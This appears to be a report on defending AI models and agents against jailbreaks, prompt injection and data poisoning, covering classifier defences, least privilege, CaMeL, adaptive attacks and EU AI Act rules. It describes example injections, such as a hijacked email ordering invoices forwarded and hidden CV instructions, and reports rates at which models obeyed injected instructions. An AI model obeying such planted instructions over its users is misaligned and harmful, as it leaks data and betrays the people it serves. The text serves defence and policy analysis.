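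The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026), judges the reply together with the question, because some replies look harmless without it. It also uses much less compute, because the full classifier no longer reads every conversation. A simple probe first checks the main model's internal activity, which the model computes anyway, and passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. If the full classifier adds 25% to the compute used for a conversation and the probe passes on 4% of conversations, the average extra compute is about $0.04\times 25\%=1\%$.

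Anthropic put the actual overhead at roughly 1% and the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests at 0.05%. In a service with a million harmless conversations a day, that means 500 wrong refusals instead of 3,800. In 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, a single method that works for every forbidden question. This is about as good as any published result for a defence of this kind, though the defence covers only a narrow range of subjects that Anthropic could describe in advance.

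Prompt injection is harder for classifiers to detect, because an injected instruction may be one that an employee could legitimately give. A classifier that sees only the email may not be able to tell whether the instruction is legitimate. Detecting an injection can also prevent the task from being completed, because tools such as Meta's PromptGuard may discard the whole email, including the information the user needed.

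Developers retrain classifiers on newly observed jailbreaks to keep them up to date. However, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that attackers can poison defences that learn from attacks.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that a program should get only the permissions its task requires. An assistant that summarises email needs to read the inbox but not to send messages, delete files or run code. In 2025, Meta's security team proposed a version of this rule for agents, in which an agent without human supervision should have at most two of these abilities within one session: reading text from untrusted sources, accessing private data, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. An attacker who wants to steal data by injection usually needs all three.

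Least privilege adds no running costs, but it makes the agent less useful. An agent that answers customers' email needs all three abilities, so Meta's rule would require a person to supervise it.

A common defence is to have agents ask the user to confirm risky actions. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy on when to stop and ask, for example before a purchase, and measured its effect in simulated workplaces. The tests contained ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions rather than injections, but injections can cause the same kind of harm. The policy reduced the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's test runs that ended in an unauthorised transaction from 38.0% to 7.4%. It helped Astra less, since Astra made fewer mistakes to begin with. Astra's unauthorised transactions fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, and its data leaks did not fall.

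A written policy that tells a model to ask for confirmation before sending email can fail against prompt injection, because it works only if the model follows it. An injected instruction that causes the model to forward invoices might also cause it to skip the confirmation. The confirmation is much more reliable if ordinary software intercepts every outgoing email and shows an employee the recipient and attachments for approval. This protects against injection only if employees read what they approve.

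### One email task in CaMeL

CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich published in 2025, uses one model to plan actions and a separate model, which can't take actions, to read untrusted text. The planning model never receives that text.

Suppose an employee writes: "Send Maria the invoice she asked for in her last email." An ordinary agent would open the email and decide on the next step with Maria's text, and any injection in it, in front of the model. CaMeL works differently:

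1. The planning model receives only the employee's request. It writes a short program that finds Maria's last email, extracts an invoice number from it, fetches that invoice, looks up Maria's address in the office's contacts, and sends her the file.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. When it reaches the extraction step, it gives the email to the reading model, which has no tools and may return only an invoice number.
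3. The software labels every value with where it came from and who is allowed to see it. The invoice number carries the label "from Maria's email", and the address carries the label "from the office's contacts".
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against fixed rules. One rule might allow invoices to go only to addresses from the office's contacts or from the employee's own request.

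Suppose an attacker has broken into Maria's account and added an order to send every invoice to an outside address. The order may well affect the reading model's output, but the model can't add a step to the program or call a tool. At worst, it can return the wrong number, which would give Maria an invoice she didn't ask for. Because the attacker has access to her account, this could still leak data, and preventing it would require a stricter rule on which invoices Maria may see.

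The employee might instead have asked the assistant to send the invoice "to the address in Maria's email". The software would then label the address as coming from an untrusted source, and would block the email or ask the employee whether to send it. CaMeL can provide this protection even if neither model recognises an attack, but only if someone has written sensible rules. It can't stop a malicious email from producing a false summary.

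CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an agent without any defence, and typically used almost three times as many tokens. The loss is greater for open-ended work, where the right next step depends on the contents of, for example, an email. An instruction such as "Deal with whatever Maria needs" doesn't give the planning model enough information to write a program, and letting Maria's email supply the missing steps would remove the separation between the plan and untrusted data.

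### Why defences have to face adaptive attacks

Researchers working on image classifiers learned that a defence can look strong only because the attack used to test it was not designed for it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Seven of them worked largely by making the model's gradients useless to an attacker. This stopped the usual attacks, which follow the gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed. The three researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and the other in part.

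*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many defences against prompt injection in language models looked effective at first but proved much less robust on other datasets and attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed that stronger adaptive attacks get past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection. Several of the researchers on the second paper worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which had a strong interest in these defences working.

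Developers have to release a defence before attackers respond to it, but in a test with a fixed set of attacks, the attacks are chosen first. Suppose a filter stops two kinds of injection completely and misses a third kind 90% of the time. If the third kind makes up 2% of a benchmark, the measured attack success rate is $0.02\times 90\%=1.8\%$. An attacker who has studied the filter will use only the third kind and succeed 90% of the time.

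How robust a model appears can depend greatly on how testers search for its weaknesses. OpenAI set up a simulated message board with instructions that appeared to come from other agents, such as to disclose private information, and kept revising the test to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had obeyed 3.77% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, followed the board's instructions in 52% of the runs in which it found the board. GPT-6 Sol did so in 11% and Astra in none. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere.

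Adaptive tests take a lot of work and are hard to compare, since a low success rate may only mean that the attacker was not very skilled. A defence that has withstood attacks by several determined groups who fully understood how it works deserves more trust than one with a lower attack success rate on a fixed benchmark.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

In December 2025, OpenAI and Britain's NCSC both concluded that prompt injection was a risk to contain rather than a flaw to fix. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and thought it unlikely ever to be fully solved. The NCSC, in David C's comparison with SQL injection, gave the technical reason that language models have no enforced boundary between instructions and data. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher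 Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security nonprofit, still called it an "unresolved problem" in June 2026.

The results since then are better than many people expected. Astra cut the success rate of GPT-Red's indirect attacks about eighteenfold in one generation, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did better than Astra's 8.5% on a version of Gray Swan's benchmark. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection" and has long been sceptical of defences, describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret by email from an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. He thinks the labs' training has made these attacks much harder.

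If those attempts were independent and equally promising, zero successes in 6,000 would make a true rate above 0.05% unlikely. But the agent had explicit instructions never to reveal the secret, and the challengers had one narrow goal. In Anthropic's own tests, attackers given 200 attempts usually succeeded against the same model when it operated a graphical interface without safeguards. The two results are compatible, and they show that one can infer little about an agent's safety just from knowing which model it uses.

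People who disagree about whether prompt injection can be solved often mean different things by "solved". Some mean a failure rate low enough for everyday use, which the best models may be close to for many tasks. Others mean a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives a database. Training has not produced such a guarantee, and the results of 2026 don't suggest that more training will. CaMeL does offer guarantees, but it does so by containing the model, the approach the NCSC recommended.

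Even a low attack success rate leaves agents at risk, because attackers can choose their targets and repeat their attacks. Suppose someone sends an injection to a million agents, and it works as often as GPT-Red's average indirect attack. It would compromise 37,700 agents if they all ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and 2,100 if they all ran on Astra, the newer model. Even 2,100 compromised agents might make the attack profitable.

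Whether 2,100 is tolerable depends on what the agents can do. If the worst outcome is a badly sorted inbox, most offices would accept the risk, as they accept occasional spam filter errors. Even after the 6,000 failed attempts, Willison advises against deploying any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. An office following this advice could let a good agent sort its mail and draft replies, but would require each payment to pass a fixed rule or be approved by a person who checks the account number.

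## What do laws, standards and security agencies require?

The European Union's AI Act will require providers of some AI systems to protect those systems against poisoned data and adversarial examples. This duty starts in December 2027 at the earliest, and the Act sets no minimum score. Most other official documents about malicious data are voluntary, and the two main American state laws on frontier models impose no specific duties on the subject.

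### Article 15 of the AI Act

Article 15, the EU AI Act's main rule on attacks, applies only to high-risk systems. These are systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement (Annex III), and systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). An office spam filter or email agent normally belongs to neither group, even if a malicious email can easily fool it.

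*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. Unlike most researchers, the Act treats deliberate attacks by outsiders as a matter of cybersecurity rather than robustness. Its robustness paragraph requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, while measures against attacks only have to suit the circumstances and the risks.

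The cybersecurity paragraph lists data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pretrained components), adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Where appropriate, providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks. The paragraph doesn't mention prompt injection, but it describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake, which is probably broad enough to include it. Jailbreaks are less clearly covered because the paragraph concerns "unauthorised third parties", and the person attempting a jailbreak may be an authorised user.

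Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't rank accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a provider has to decide how to balance them when they conflict. For example, a developer who uses the TRADES training method sets the balance between standard and robust accuracy with a single number, and the Act doesn't determine which balance is appropriate.

Providers must state their system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested, but there is no agreed way to express them. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but that provision doesn't mention cybersecurity. A provider that must publish an accuracy figure but can describe resistance to attack in its own terms has some reason to favour accuracy over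 resistance to attack.

### Later deadlines and missing standards

Article 15 was due to apply to the Annex III uses from August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the date for systems in regulated products. One reason was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents meant to turn the Act's general wording into detailed specifications. If a provider follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

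The European Commission requested these standards in May 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate areas among the ten that the standards should cover. By late October 2026, only a standard on quality management was in place.

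The draft cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out measures for each attack that Article 15 names. It also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, and counts tampering with the documents a system retrieves as data poisoning. Its stated scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. The section on acceptance criteria for tests is less than a page long, which leaves little room to set pass marks for systems as different as a CV scanner and a medical device.

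Germany's public consultation on the draft ended on 15 July, according to the German standards body DIN (2026). To save time, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) allows AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the consultation goes well. Any comments then have to wait for the next version, so a standard could be published with weaknesses that reviewers had already pointed out. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are made in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

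Systems already on the market get a further exemption. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This makes sense for a machine whose risks stay constant, but a system's resistance to attack can decline without any change in design, because attackers improve.

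### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. Developers must document their training data, including where it came from and how they cleaned it. Stricter rules apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Their developers must carry out adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks they find and secure the model against theft and tampering. Systemic risk means harm on a very large scale, so a prompt injection that harmed a single office would hardly count. Both sets of rules have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later.

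A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can comply. Signatories commit to safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. The code suggests filtering training data and checking it for signs of tampering, among other measures, but doesn't set a maximum acceptable attack success rate. Following the code doesn't create a presumption of compliance, although the Commission presents it as comparable to harmonised standards. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

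Much of the code is about how a company organises itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets one commitment, under which a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. Somebody should therefore be answerable for a poisoned model, but the commitment doesn't specify how much poisoned training data a model should withstand.

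### Guidance and state laws

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, gives standards writers a common vocabulary. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain jointly published advice on securing the data that AI systems use. The British government issued a code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, later based a standard on it. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

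| Document | Legal force | Poisoned training data | Malicious inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 | Appropriate measures | Appropriate measures |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | Binding now | Records of sources and cleaning | Adversarial testing |
| NIST taxonomy | None | Definitions, defences and their limits | Definitions, defences and their limits |
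| Joint agency advice | Voluntary | Provenance records, checksums, digital signatures | Not the main subject |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Records of where public data came from | Security tests, limited permissions |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Binding for large frontier developers | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

The voluntary documents are generally more practical than the laws. The joint advice covers both poisoning methods that Carlini and colleagues described, and recommends using checksums to guard against attackers who buy expired domains. The UK code recommends recording the address of each scraped page and the date of collection. If somebody reports a poisoned page years later, the developer can then check whether the model trained on it. The code also calls for limiting an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs, which fits the NCSC's view that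 prompt injection is a risk to contain.

The two state laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Under SB 53, this includes publishing how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification. This wording probably doesn't cover a poisoned web page, because the page changes the weights through the developer's own training run. Developers can address poisoning in the safety frameworks they publish, but neither law specifically requires it.

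### What a recruitment system's provider would have to show

Suppose a company sells a system that reads CVs and ranks the applicants. Some applicants will hide white text in their CVs telling the system to put them first. Somebody who supplies the company with past hiring records could also falsify them. Employment is one of the uses whose rules now start on 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review notes. For a new product, the provider would then have to show:

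- a risk assessment that covers foreseeable misuse and attacks, which here should include hidden instructions and falsified records
- where the training data came from, how the company prepared it, and what protects it and any pretrained model from tampering
- the system's accuracy, the metrics used, and the levels of robustness and cybersecurity it has tested
- how the system copes with accidental problems, such as badly scanned CVs
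- how the company would detect an attack, respond to it and repair the damage
- if the system keeps learning from recruiters' decisions, how the company stops biased results from feeding back into it
- logs, technical documentation and a plan for monitoring the system after sale.

The provider of a hiring system normally assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the product in an EU database. No outside body has to test it before it goes on sale.

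*Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no questions such as whether the provider has documented error rates and completed robustness test reports. These questions are easy to audit, but a provider could answer yes to both even if the reports showed that most attacks worked.

### No agreed number

The provider might hide well-known attack instructions in 300 CVs and find that none of them changes the ranking. If 1% of such attacks worked, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. The provider could therefore report with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of these attacks succeed.

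That figure covers only attacks like the 300 in the test. An applicant with a trial account could instead keep rewriting a CV until it ranked first, then send it to an employer who uses the same product. The choice of attacker can also change the result enormously. Gray Swan's newer automated attacker usually beat Claude Opus 5 in coding scenarios where the older one had nearly always failed. A provider that reported only the older attacker's result would be accurate but would omit the model's weakness to the newer one.

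Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but doesn't state a threat model, which is the main obstacle to enforcing it. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey of Attacks, Defenses, and Standards* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as holding only within a stated threat model. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, also find shortcomings in the Act's provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those of machine-learning research.

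Even if everyone agreed on which attacker to defend against, someone would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable. If 20 applicants for each job hide instructions in their applications and 1% of them succeed, roughly one job in five gets a manipulated ranking. A small employer that hires twice a year may not mind much, but if the product handles 10,000 vacancies, about 2,000 applicants gain an unfair advantage.

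Resistance to poisoning is harder to test than resistance to malicious CVs. The provider would have to poison copies of its own training data, retrain the system on each and look for damage. Even if the system passed, a different poison might still work. Certificates don't depend on a choice of particular attacks, but someone still has to choose the size of attack they cover.

### Fixed tests or process duties?

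A regulator could require every hiring system to pass the same test, much as carmakers have to crash-test cars at a set speed. Employers could then compare products, and providers would know in advance what they had to achieve. A common test would also stop providers from choosing a weak attacker to test against. Without one, a company that tests its product thoroughly will probably report worse figures than a careless competitor.

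Unlike the barrier in a car crash test, attackers adapt to the systems they target. Once a set of test attacks is public, providers can train on it, and their scores will improve more than their resistance to new attacks. A secret set would stay useful for longer, though providers would learn about it from repeated testing. Standards also take years to write. A test fixed in May 2023, when the Commission requested its standards, would have come only a few months after Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection.

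Duties to follow a process, such as assessing risks, keeping records and monitoring attacks, don't go out of date as quickly as required tests, and they suit systems that no single test could cover. Some, such as keeping provenance records, are valuable in themselves. But a provider can follow every procedure and still sell a system that is easy to fool. Tekeste and colleagues note that governance gives no direct technical assurance of robustness.

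It is probably better to prescribe how providers test than to prescribe a fixed set of attacks. A standard for hiring systems could require independent testers who know the defences, have a trial account, get a set number of attempts and use new attacks every year. Tekeste and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers use strong adaptive attacks and report standard and robust accuracy under equal attack budgets. Regulators would still have to set the pass mark, and results would vary with the testers' skill. Good testers are also expensive, which would burden small providers most.

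A fixed rule works well for some protections because compliance doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. For example, a standard could require hiring software to discard any text in a CV that a human reader wouldn't see. An inspector could check compliance in an afternoon, and applicants who wanted to manipulate the ranking would have to put their instructions to the software where a recruiter might read them.
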